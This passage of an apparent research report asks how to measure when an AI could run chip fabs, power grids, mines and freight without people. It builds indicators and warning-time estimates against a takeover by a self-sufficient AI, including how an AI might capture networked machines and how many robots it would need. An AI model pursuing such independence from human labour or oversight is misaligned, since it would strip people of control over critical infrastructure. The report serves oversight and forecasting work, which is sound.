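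Whether an AI could seize a machine depends on the machine's security, which companies have good reason not to discuss in public. Researchers could instead count the machines that accept new instructions over a network. This count would overstate the number that an AI could capture, but it would exclude equipment that someone has to reprogram by hand.

### Humanoid robots or automated tasks

Lee would track the number and abilities of humanoid robots, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would instead track how many tasks across the AI production chain have been taken over by machines of any kind.

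They agree about more than this suggests, since Cotra also wants to track the quality of robotic hands and the rate at which companies build humanoids. Their larger dispute is over what limits the robots. Cotra thinks it is their intelligence more than their bodies. If she is right, better software could make many existing humanoids useful at once, so it would be informative to count even robots that do little work today.

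Lee expects robots' bodies to remain a problem. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. He thinks perfect hands matter less, since cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines with, say, bigger knobs.

If Lee is right, a count of humanoids is misleading unless we also know how often they need repair. Suppose that 10,000 robots each break down once a week and that each repair takes a person four hours. The repairs take 40,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 1,000 people. If the same robots break down once a year instead, about 20 people can maintain them.

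Cotra's measure has a weakness too, because the share of tasks that machines do depends on how researchers divide up the work. If a mine's work consists of 100 tasks and machines do 99 of them, the share is 99%. If a researcher splits the last task into 50 smaller ones, the share falls to 66%, though nothing at the mine has changed. Weighting tasks by working hours solves this problem but gives too little weight to rare, essential tasks, such as emergency repairs that may take only a few hours a year. A list of the tasks that people still do would be more informative than the percentage. Progress in humanoid robots would then help show how soon machines might take over those tasks.

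| Measure | Tracks dependence on people? | Observable? | Hard to distort? | Moves early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot density | Weakly | Yes, every year | No; workforce revisions alone can change it greatly | Yes |
| Unattended running time | Well, for a single plant | Yes, with access to plant records | Only if the records include remote help | Yes |
| Retained output | Directly | Only in short trials | Fairly, if inspectors set the conditions | No; it stays at zero until adequacy |
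| Automation scales | For operation but not upkeep | Yes | Partly; grades are broad | Yes |
| Humanoid count, cost and repair rate | For varied jobs and repairs | Count and price, yes; repair rates, often not | Partly; idle robots inflate the count | Perhaps not, if specialised machines come first |
| Share of tasks automated | Well, if it includes rare tasks | Only through surveys | No; it depends on how surveyors divide the work | Yes |

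Unattended running time is the best candidate for routine use, because it is directly relevant and changes gradually. Occasional trials that measure retained output could check whether plants with long unattended running times can manage without people.

### Combining the stages

The readings from separate stages must be combined to assess the whole chain. Averaging them can mislead badly, because one missing stage can stop everything. If 49 of 50 essential stages could run perfectly without people and the last could not run at all, average retained output would be 98%, but the chain would produce nothing once stocks ran out.

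Reporting only the weakest stage avoids this error. When all the stages must work in fixed proportions, the chain can produce no more than its weakest stage allows. But this figure may give no warning. The table below shows an imaginary chain of 50 essential stages. Each stage's retained output rises from zero to 80% when machines take it over.

| Year | Stages that machines can run | Average retained output | Weakest stage | Stages that still need people |
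|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16% | 0% | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 40% | 0% | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 64% | 0% | 10 |
| 4 | 49 | 78% | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Between years 4 and 5, the chain goes from being unable to run without people to producing 80% of its normal output, but the average rises by only two percentage points. The weakest-stage figure shows the change clearly, but only once it has happened. Weighting the average by employment could make it an even worse measure, since a stage that relies on a few dozen irreplaceable engineers would hardly count.

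The weakest-stage figure is also sensitive to mistakes. If surveyors wrongly recorded one stage as zero, the whole figure would be zero. It could also be too high if they left an essential stage off the map.

A profile, which lists readings for each stage separately, would give earlier warning. In this example, it would show the number of stages that still needed people falling from 40 to 25, then 10, then 1. It could also show how long each stage runs unattended, how long stocks of its product last and which tasks people still do there. Someone reading it in year 4 could find the last stage that depended on people and judge how soon machines might take it over.

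It is harder to base an alarm on a profile than on a single number. Researchers would have to agree on a rule in advance, such as sounding the alarm when fewer than ten essential stages still need people. Some stages are harder to automate than others, so automating the last ten could take one year or ten. The rule should therefore also depend on what kind of work is left.

### The IMD AI Safety Clock

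The *AI Safety Clock*, from the Swiss business school IMD, is an example of a composite that covers many different developments. IMD modelled it on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created to show how close humanity was to destroying itself. Midnight on IMD's clock is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do significant harm. IMD (2024) first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD (2025) moved it from 24 minutes to 20, its largest single change up to then, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March.

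The clock tracks three features of AI: sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it acts without human input) and execution (what it can do in the physical world). IMD's team monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combines the results with its own research and expert opinion. The team also considers regulation. Michael Wade, who directs the project, says effective rules could slow the clock or turn it back.

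Execution is the part most relevant to industrial automation, but IMD defines it broadly enough to include infrastructure, social networks and weapons. In March 2026 IMD cited the robot maker Figure AI, whose humanoids were working around the clock, and Toyota's use of humanoids in its operations. It also cited growing drone production in Ukraine and the Pentagon's plans for military AI. These developments may well make AI more dangerous, but none of them shows whether a mine or power station could run without people.

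IMD's account of its method gives no weights or separate scores for the three features, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the two-minute move came from execution. Because regulation also affects the clock, a strict new law could offset a large advance in automation and leave the time unchanged. A minute also has no fixed meaning, because IMD does not define the distance that the clock measures. When the clock stood at 29 minutes to midnight, Wade wrote in *I Launched the AI Safety Clock* that humanity was about halfway to uncontrolled AGI. The nine-minute advance in the first year is not a sound basis for calculating when the clock will reach midnight. IMD says that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI and that it aims to inform people and encourage discussion.

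Critics have raised similar objections to the Doomsday Clock. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that some dismiss it as a stunt based on subjective judgements, and others fear that repeated warnings will make people stop listening. Faster, Please!'s *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* objects that it combines nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and other dangers in one countdown, and notes that it moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near-misses. The complaint about mixing unlike risks also applies to IMD's clock. A composite for the AI production chain could avoid much of the problem by leaving out regulation and weapons, and by publishing the reading for every stage so that readers who disagreed with the weights could apply their own.

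## What people still do in chip fabs, power, mining and freight

Researchers could start by testing these measures on chip fabrication, electric power, mining and freight, which AI depends on. Each reading below is labeled *measured* if someone has counted or timed it directly, *inferred* if it follows from other facts, and *unknown* if the evidence supports no figure. Companies tend to publish how many people they employ rather than how long their plants could run without them, so most readings of unattended running time and retained output are inferred or unknown.

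### Running a chip fab

Turning a silicon wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML (2026), the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. At TSMC, machines carry wafers between steps, and scheduling software that uses AI routes them. The company is extending this automated transport to connect separate areas of its fabs and has developed a new wafer carrier for its chip-packaging plants. Other AI systems detect failing equipment and inspect wafers for defects. ASML's measuring tools send corrections straight to the printing machines, which can adjust their settings from one wafer to the next.

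In chip fabs, people still service the machines, replace worn parts, find out why a batch of wafers came out badly and adapt the process to new chips. TSMC's annual report for 2025 gives a measured count of its employees.

| Job at TSMC | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
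| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

The number of technicians at TSMC grew by only 2% in a year when its revenue rose by 32%. Machines may be taking over routine work on the fab floor, but revenue also rises when a company charges more for each chip. The minimum number of people needed to run the fabs is unknown. It would include the engineers who keep today's fabs running but not those who develop future processes, and TSMC presumably counts both as professionals. The headcount also leaves out contractors, including more than 1,800 security staff.

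If all 24,917 technicians worked in shifts, with five employees for each round-the-clock post, about 5,000 would be on duty at any moment. TSMC probably wouldn't employ so many if its fabs could run for days without help. As a rough estimate, a whole fab probably runs for well under a day before someone has to step in, although many of these interventions may involve one machine among hundreds and not affect production.

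TSMC is also introducing robots, and it uses wearable devices to help teams in different places work together. Cotra imagines an AI directing unskilled workers, who would need similar devices.

### What the engineers know

Lee and Cotra disagree about how soon AI could learn what chip engineers know. TSMC has written down a good deal of this knowledge in a register of trade secrets, to which its staff added 656,387 entries between 2013 and 2025. An AI with access to the register would have much more to learn from than textbooks. But someone who had read the entries might still be unable to run a machine. TSMC plans its training on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal education and training.

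The history of one ASML machine offers some support to both Lee and Cotra. ASML introduced the PAS 5500 printing machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. About ten years ago, ASML started a programme to keep them running until at least 2035. By then some of the electronics were obsolete, and experienced engineers were retiring and taking their knowledge with them. ASML's staff have had to recover documentation and reverse-engineer parts. As Lee would expect, even the manufacturer had trouble retaining what its engineers knew. But it could recover much of this knowledge by studying the machines, which is how Cotra thinks a capable AI would learn.

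ASML estimates that customers still use about 95% of the chip-printing machines it has sold in the past 30 years. An AI that settled for older chips could therefore keep using these machines for decades, as long as something could service them.

### Engineers from the machine makers

Fabs also depend on engineers who work for their suppliers. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML earned about €8.2 billion from maintenance and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its total sales of €32.7 billion. Some of that money paid for upgrades that make machines faster, so the figure overstates how much fabs spend just to keep running. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 full-time-equivalent staff and 5,100 suppliers, which gives an idea of how many organisations a single type of machine depends on.

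In January 2026 ASML announced plans that could cut a net 1,700 positions, mostly leadership roles in its technology and IT departments. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that manufacturing, sales and customer support would keep growing. ASML says its customer support engineers already use AI to diagnose machines and plan preventive maintenance. AI can thus help them find faults faster without replacing the person who opens the machine.

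A count of a fab's workers should include its suppliers' engineers and record how often they visit. If a fab halved its own staff but visiting engineers took over the same work, it would be no closer to running without people.

### Repairing a damaged fab

A fab needs a lot of labour when something goes wrong. Earthquakes damaged three fabs in Toshiba's semiconductor group between 2011 and 2024, and Toshiba (2025) describes what delayed each recovery.

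| Fab and earthquake | Time to normal output | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iwate, 2011 | 80 days | Repairing exhaust ducts; repairing and checking machines |
| Oita, 2022 | 36 days | Obtaining replacement quartz parts for furnaces |
| Kaga, 2024 | 35 days | Repairing exhaust ducts, with few workers available |

Toshiba's Iwate fab lost power and water for two days and was so badly damaged that the company abandoned its older production line. Toshiba then reinforced its ducts and ceilings, and the buildings at Oita came through with little damage. Most machines there worked again within about two weeks, but some needed new quartz parts. The company had to check the detailed specification of each part before using it and has since built a database to speed this up.

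The Kaga fab never lost power or water, but the earthquake struck on New Year's Day, during a long holiday, and Toshiba had trouble finding people to mend the cracked ducts. The ducts were in cramped spaces without enough lighting or scaffolding. Three weeks passed before work on the production machines could begin, even though contractors, suppliers and Toshiba's other sites sent experienced engineers.

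Renesas, another Japanese chipmaker, needed even more outside help at its Naka fab. After a fire there in March 2021, as many as 1,600 people a day came from construction companies and from the makers of its equipment and materials, according to Evertiq's *Renesas resumes operations at fire damaged facility*. They cleaned the floors, walls and ceilings and replaced the air filters, and the clean room reopened after three weeks. Based on the daily peak of 1,600 people, this took at most about 34,000 person-days of work. Production resumed eight days later at less than 10% of the previous level, and the company expected full production to take about six more weeks, according to Evertiq's *Renesas' Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May*. After the 2011 earthquake damaged the same fab, more than 2,000 outside workers joined the repairs, according to Evertiq (2011).

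A robot workforce large enough for routine maintenance would be too small for a bad accident. An AI would need spare robots on site or working transport to bring them from other sites. Researchers would likewise underestimate the minimum human crew for a fab if they counted only the people it needs on an ordinary day.

Fabs recover much faster when the damage is minor. TSMC (2025) reported that a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 forced it to scrap some wafers but caused no structural damage. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) says the advanced Fab 18 was fully operational two days after the earthquake, while the timetable for the older Fab 14 was still uncertain. After a magnitude 7.0 earthquake late on 27 December 2025, TSMC evacuated a few fabs in Hsinchu. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) cites supply-chain sources who expected nearly full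 production as early as 29 December, though some furnace parts had broken and sensitive machines needed recalibrating.

The Hsinchu evacuation cannot show how much an undamaged fab would have produced without people, because the shaking that sent them outside also disturbed the machines. Fabs in the region may also stop on purpose. Toshiba's fabs detect the first tremors and bring the printing machines to a controlled halt before the main shock arrives. Machines can therefore shut down part of a fab safely by themselves, but people restart it.

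Earthquakes also limit how long TSMC's fabs in Taiwan could run unattended, however reliable their machines became. TSMC lost about NT$3 billion from the April 2024 earthquake and NT$5.3 billion from those of January 2025, after insurance. The December earthquake was the third disruption in 21 months. An AI could rely on TSMC's sites in Arizona and Germany, which have fewer earthquakes, but most of the company's advanced production is in Taiwan. The earthquake recovery system that TSMC is building for its automated transport is worth watching because it would automate part of the recovery.

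### Power stations

Nuclear plants need far more staff per gigawatt of capacity than gas, wind or solar plants. Before the war in Ukraine, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant employed about 1,900 people per gigawatt, and American nuclear plants typically employ 500 to 1,000. A modern one-gigawatt gas plant needs only a few dozen people. Wind and solar farms need perhaps 50 to 100 per gigawatt, and many sites are empty for most of the day because operators control them remotely. The comparison is inferred, since all of these figures except Zaporizhzhia's are rough industry averages.

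Wind and solar farms seldom run at full power, so measuring staff per gigawatt of capacity makes them look less dependent on labour than they are. A solar farm with 50 workers per gigawatt of capacity that averaged a quarter of its maximum output would have 200 workers per gigawatt delivered. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant with 700 workers, running at 90% of capacity, would have about 780 per gigawatt delivered.

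Power plants also depend on workers elsewhere. A gas-fired power plant may have 30 employees, but it can stop within hours if workers at the wells, processing plants and pipelines do not keep the gas flowing. A reactor holds enough fuel for well over a year, but refuelling it takes hundreds of extra contractors. It is also unlikely to run that long unattended, because reactors shut down automatically when conditions stray outside safe limits, and operators have to find the cause and restart them.

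Solar power is the best candidate for running unattended for long periods because it needs no fuel, but dust reduces its output. S&P Global (2023) pictured people cleaning solar panels by hand at one of BHP's iron ore mines in Western Australia, a job that mining companies hoped to give to robots. A large solar farm's output after a year without cleaning or repair would depend on the local dust and rain and on how often its inverters, which convert its current for the grid, fail. Operators should have the records to estimate this.

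### Restarting and repairing the grid

Most electrical substations have no permanent staff, and grid operators open and close the switches from distant control rooms. This makes restarting the grid after a blackout easier to automate than repairing broken lines.

In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. The equipment was largely intact, and the operators had restored almost all supply by the next morning. They used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, imported electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected the network area by area. Much of this was remote switching, which an AI in control of the grid's software might be able to do. But the AI could not import electricity from neighbouring countries if every grid had failed.

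After a hurricane, crews have to clear fallen trees, put up poles and join cables. American utilities bring in tens of thousands of workers from other states after the worst storms, and the repairs can take weeks. Drones can help find the damage, but crews still repair it. How long a grid could run unattended therefore depends on the weather as well as its machinery. Nobody knows how long that is for any large grid, although utilities could estimate it from records of how often a fault needed a crew.

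### Data centres

A data centre needs few people for the amount of power it uses. Technicians replace failed drives, fans and chips, while contractors look after the generators and cooling equipment.

Microsoft's Project Natick tested how servers fare without technicians. Engineers sealed more than 800 servers in a steel cylinder and left it on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. The engineers suspected that the nitrogen inside the cylinder had prevented corrosion, and that having nobody there to bump into the equipment had also helped. The trial is close to a direct measurement of retained output, which was high.

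But the conditions were favourable. Power and data came by cable from the shore, the sea provided cooling, and the servers did not use densely packed AI chips, which need heavy cooling. The experiment suggests that servers might run for years without technicians if everything around them worked, but it does not show how long the pumps and transformers of an AI data centre would last.

Robots have fetched tapes in large data archives for decades, a repetitive job in a space designed for it. Fixing a coolant leak or replacing a transformer is much harder for robots. The share of such repairs that they do in commercial data centres is unknown.

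### Mines

Driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock out of open pits. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous or autonomous-ready trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The number of driverless trucks is lower, because the count includes trucks that could drive themselves but still have drivers.

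Most of the recent growth in autonomous mining trucks has been in China, where the number rose from 562 in 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025, according to Mining Technology's *China global leader autonomous surface mining trucks*, and has nearly doubled since. Australia, which had the most until recently, has added them slowly. GlobalData counted 975 there in May 2023, 927 in 2024 and 1,024 in July 2025. The dip in 2024 may reflect a revised count rather than fewer trucks.

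China's share of driverless trucks overstates its share of the work they can do. Skillings, a mining trade magazine, describes an order for 800 driverless trucks for the Xinjiang region, including a model in the 90-tonne class. Pitts (2026) reports that Komatsu's 1,000th driverless truck in its largest class can carry 290 tonnes. If every Chinese truck carried 90 tonnes and every other one 290, China would have two thirds of the trucks but only about 40% of the carrying capacity. A gauge should also count only trucks in service, because a signed contract like the Xinjiang order doesn't mean that the trucks are working.

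Driverless machines are still a small part of mining. They make up 4.2% of all haul trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, according to a GlobalData estimate in Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks are autonomous or ready to be. S&P Global counted 25 mines using driverless trucks in Australia in 2022 and 19 in the rest of the world. Australia has several hundred mines, so fewer than one in ten used them that year. The current share of mines using them is unknown for both Australia and China.

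Researchers should also ask what these mines produce, because coal feeds power stations, but chips and power lines need copper, quartz and many other minerals. Large coal pits have been important testing grounds for driverless trucks in China. The trucks are now spreading to mines for some of these other minerals, and Pitts mentions a fleet of 33 at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona.

In mines, people still place the explosives, repair the machinery and operate most of the excavators that load the trucks. Drilling is more automated. Thiess, a contract mining company, has been adding driverless trucks and drills for more than a decade, according to AusIMM's *IMARC 2025 productivity and innovation spotlight on automation*. The plants that crush and concentrate the ore run largely from control rooms, but crews have to replace the steel linings that the rock wears away. Skillings notes that driverless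 haulage underground also needs maintenance procedures, rules for letting people in safely, and regular updates to its digital maps as the tunnels advance.

Refuelling alone keeps a mine from running unattended for long. A large diesel haul truck needs fuel about once a day, so someone would have to refuel a truck every 44 minutes on average in a fleet of 33. Battery trucks with automatic chargers would remove this job, and the trucks in the Xinjiang order are electric. The gauge should record how a mine refuels its trucks as well as how many drive themselves. How much output a mine would retain after a month without people is unknown, but it is probably close to zero at any mine that relies on blasting, because the trucks would run out of broken rock.

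### Freight

Driverless trucks have begun carrying commercial freight on American roads, though in very small numbers. Aurora, one of the main developers, had 25 trucks operating in mid-2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The trucks brought in $2 million in the second quarter, and the company lost $270 million. Aurora (2026) plans to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year and says customers have already reserved all of them. The United States has millions of heavy trucks, so even 200 would do a tiny share of the work.

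A person in the cab can make a driverless truck look less capable than it is. Aurora has carried an observer on some driverless runs because a partner company asked for one, and it planned to start running its new truck model without observers in the second quarter of 2026. A survey that counted people in cabs would have recorded a worker on those runs even though software was driving. Its count would drop as soon as the observers left, even if the software had not improved.

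People still load driverless trucks, inspect and refuel them, and recover those that break down. Remote staff also advise driverless vehicles that encounter something unfamiliar. At 90 kilometres an hour, a truck with a 2,000-kilometre range would run out of fuel in about 22 hours, so it can run unattended for less than a day. This estimate is inferred from range and speed, and a flat tyre could make the time much shorter.

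At the most automated container ports, including terminals in Rotterdam and Shanghai, cranes and driverless vehicles move containers between the quayside and the stacks. Office staff take over lifts that the cranes cannot finish, and dockworkers secure containers on the ships. Warehouses still employ many people alongside robots. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but it also employed about 1.5 million people, many of them to pick and pack goods.

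Crewless shipping is at an earlier stage. The Norwegian fertiliser company Yara ordered a small electric container ship, the *Yara Birkeland*, intending it to sail eventually without a crew, but the ship entered commercial service in 2022 with one. Large container ships carry 20 or more people, who maintain the engines during weeks at sea. Many ships leave their engine rooms unstaffed overnight, with an alarm to wake an engineer. Their logs would show how often the alarm goes off, so unattended running time is easier to measure in shipping than in many other industries.

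### The readings compared

Judging by the recoveries at Naka and Kaga, repairing a damaged fab is the least automated stage found in these four industries. Repairing power lines after a storm may depend on people just as much, and it would matter sooner, because an AI would lose power long before it ran out of chips.

| Industry | People needed | Automation of normal operation | Unattended running time | Retained output after a month without people |
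|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabs | Measured for TSMC's staff: 90,557. Unknown for the minimum crew | Inferred: high for transport and scheduling, low for maintenance | Inferred: well under a day for a whole fab | Unknown |
| Power and data centres | Inferred: 500 to 1,900 per gigawatt for nuclear; under 100 on site for gas, wind and solar | Inferred: high for switching and control, low for line repair | Unknown for the grid. Measured for sealed servers with outside power: two years | Unknown for the grid. Measured as high for the sealed servers |
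| Mining | Unknown | Measured: about 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders | Inferred: about a day for a diesel truck, minutes for a fleet | Inferred: near zero where mines rely on blasting |
| Freight | Unknown | Measured for one company: 25 driverless trucks | Inferred: under a day for a truck | Unknown |

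## Estimating how much warning the gauge would give

Repairing a damaged fab or power line still takes so many people that an alarm for self-sufficient AI would probably not go off today. If it did go off later, its usefulness would depend on how much time was left, which can be none if automation grows quickly or the figures arrive late.

### Calculating the warning time

Suppose that an AI needs a certain number of working robots to do without people, and that the alarm goes off when the world has a fraction *a* of that number. If the number of robots doubles every *D* months and the figures arrive *R* months late, the warning time in months is

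*W* = *D* × log₂(1/*a*) − *R*

If the alarm is set at 1% of the dangerous number of robots, the number must grow 100-fold to reach the danger level. Six doublings multiply it by 64 and seven by 128, so this takes about 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100). The warning would be about 6.6 years if the number doubles every year, or about 20 months if it doubles every three months.

Much of this warning time would pass before the annual statistics came out. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reported the 2024 count on 25 September 2025. The figures for 2025 came out just as late, and those for robot density not until November 2026. China matters most, because its factories installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to the federation's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots*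 (2026). Yet in June 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (2026) still had no preliminary Chinese figures for 2025. If the number of robots passed the alarm level in December, the public would find out about nine months later, but if it did so in January, the delay would be about 21 months, because the count at the end of that year would be the first to show it.

Governments also need time to act. They can move quickly when they already have the legal power. Binder mentions, for example, that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Passing new laws takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The table below allows governments one year to act and assumes an alarm at 1%.

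| Time for robots to double | From alarm level to danger | Warning time with annual statistics | Time left after a year of government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 80 months | 59 to 71 months | 47 to 59 months |
| 6 months | 40 months | 19 to 31 months | 7 to 19 months |
| 3 months | 20 months | −1 to 11 months | None; action comes 1 to 13 months too late |

Lowering the alarm level adds less warning time when growth is faster. Setting it at 0.1% instead of 1% would trigger the alarm 3.3 doublings earlier, which is 40 months at one doubling a year but only 10 at one every three months. Faster publication adds the same number of months at any growth rate. A monthly count published within a month would cut the longest delay from 21 months to two.

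The calculation also depends on how many robots an AI would need, which nobody knows. Cotra imagines an AI civilisation with millions of bodies, while Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion robots to replace human workers. If an agency assumed a billion and set its alarm at 1% of that, the alarm would go off at 10 million robots. It would give no advance warning if 10 million turned out to be enough.

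### How fast people could build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how production would respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It starts from current output and recent growth, then looks at how much past emergencies sped up the production of other complex goods.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Doubling time after a surge in demand |
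|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | 5 to 6 months, before allowing for shortages |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years | 10 to 16 months |

(The last figure for humanoids follows from a scenario in which their output rises from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 10 and 30 million three years later.)

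The recent growth in humanoid robots is a weak guide to future growth. It started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because they can't yet do much useful work. Counting such robots could also set off the gauge's alarm too early. If an AI needed 5 million humanoids, an alarm set at 1% would go off at 50,000, and on the present trend the world would have passed that number during 2026. The count should therefore include only robots that can do a worker's job.

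The emergencies are mostly wars. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year once the country had mobilised. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on world output of small piloted drones, raising its annual growth factor from 1.11 to 1.32. In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They are unsure whether this range is too low for robots, since robots that could replace workers would be worth far more than anything in the comparison, or too high, since wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

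Building new factories causes an initial delay. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Most Western countries need two years or more, although refitting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. These workers would barely show up in a survey of total industrial employment.

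Precision reducers are the robot part most likely to run short. These are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The report's basic design uses six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thigh. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them were used for that. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

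Considering factories and parts together, they estimate how many humanoids a year the world could produce by the end of 2030 if the surge came at the end of 2027. They call 1.5 to 3 million "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible, but say more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The range of 1.5 to 3 million implies that output doubles every nine or ten months from 2025 onwards. At that pace, an alarm at 1% would give about five years of warning, minus the reporting delay.

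These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Denain and Rivière do not model a superintelligent AI directing the work, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, though they expect robots to shorten the timetable once the first few waves are in use. These omissions matter a great deal because a takeover by a self-sufficient AI would involve both.

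### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers the case that the Epoch report leaves out. It divides the growth of an automated economy into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, making them more productive. Then robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. Finally, very small machines copy themselves and build things on a microscopic scale.

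Forethought estimates that the number of robots would initially double about once a year, and it uses two methods to get this figure. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturing added value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and machinery, so factories that made only more factories could double in roughly two years. Forethought thinks skilled AI management could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

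The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and so earn back a $100,000 price in five months. But that price assumes the robots can be made in existing factories, and a rapidly growing robot population would need new ones built quickly. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Forethought then halves that figure on the assumption that AI replaces expensive human engineers and managers.

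Neither method is precise. Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Its main text puts the doubling time at about a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". If the doubling time were three years, an alarm at 1% would give two decades of warning instead of six and a half years.

Growth would probably also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. From the experience of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Starting from a doubling time of one year, and with the growth rate doubling after every *k* doublings, the time that a 1% alarm leaves is

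*T* = (*k* / ln 2) × (1 − 0.01^(1/*k*)) years

If *k* is 3, this comes to 3.4 years instead of 6.6. It is 4.3 years if *k* is 5, and only 17 months if *k* is 1. So even if nobody expects robots to start by doubling every three months, an alarm designed for yearly doublings could give far less warning than intended. Forethought uses animals as a guide to the eventual limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

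Binder reaches a similar starting speed from better data. Using the American tables for 402 industries, he estimates that an economy could double roughly every year if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. Including construction time, each doubling would still take well under two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

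Longer posts on the same approach allow some checks. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* finds a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year if factories run almost around the clock, which implies a doubling time of about ten and a half months (ln 2 / 0.79). *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds a separate construction delay for each industry, which lengthens the doubling time to about a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, and factories kept today's hours, the economy would still double in a little over two years.

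The economy could not grow at this speed immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change from today's mix of industries, without letting people's consumption fall. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy, which everything else needs, takes about four years to double and roughly half as long to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

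Robots would therefore multiply well before total energy output changed much. An AI that aimed only to keep itself running would need no more power than people already produce, but it would need robots to maintain that supply. A gauge based on a boom in power generation would therefore give a late warning.

Chip production could slow industrial growth. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* thought that the difficulty of expanding advanced chip production might be the main limit. The author replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that the problem might not show up in the tables because chips are counted within a larger industry. Chip production would then be one of the "weak links" that Jones and Tonetti describe. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes from a review of economic models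 that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically. This is consistent with chips being a limit, because full automation means that no weak links remain.

### The record of automation in practice

Lee expects automation to be slower because he has seen delivery robots spread more slowly than he expected. About six years before his interview with Cotra, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunches along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were small. He doesn't think the robots needed any major technical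 breakthrough.

His other example is driverless cars. Waymo's software now works, but he expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build vehicles and win approval from regulators. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

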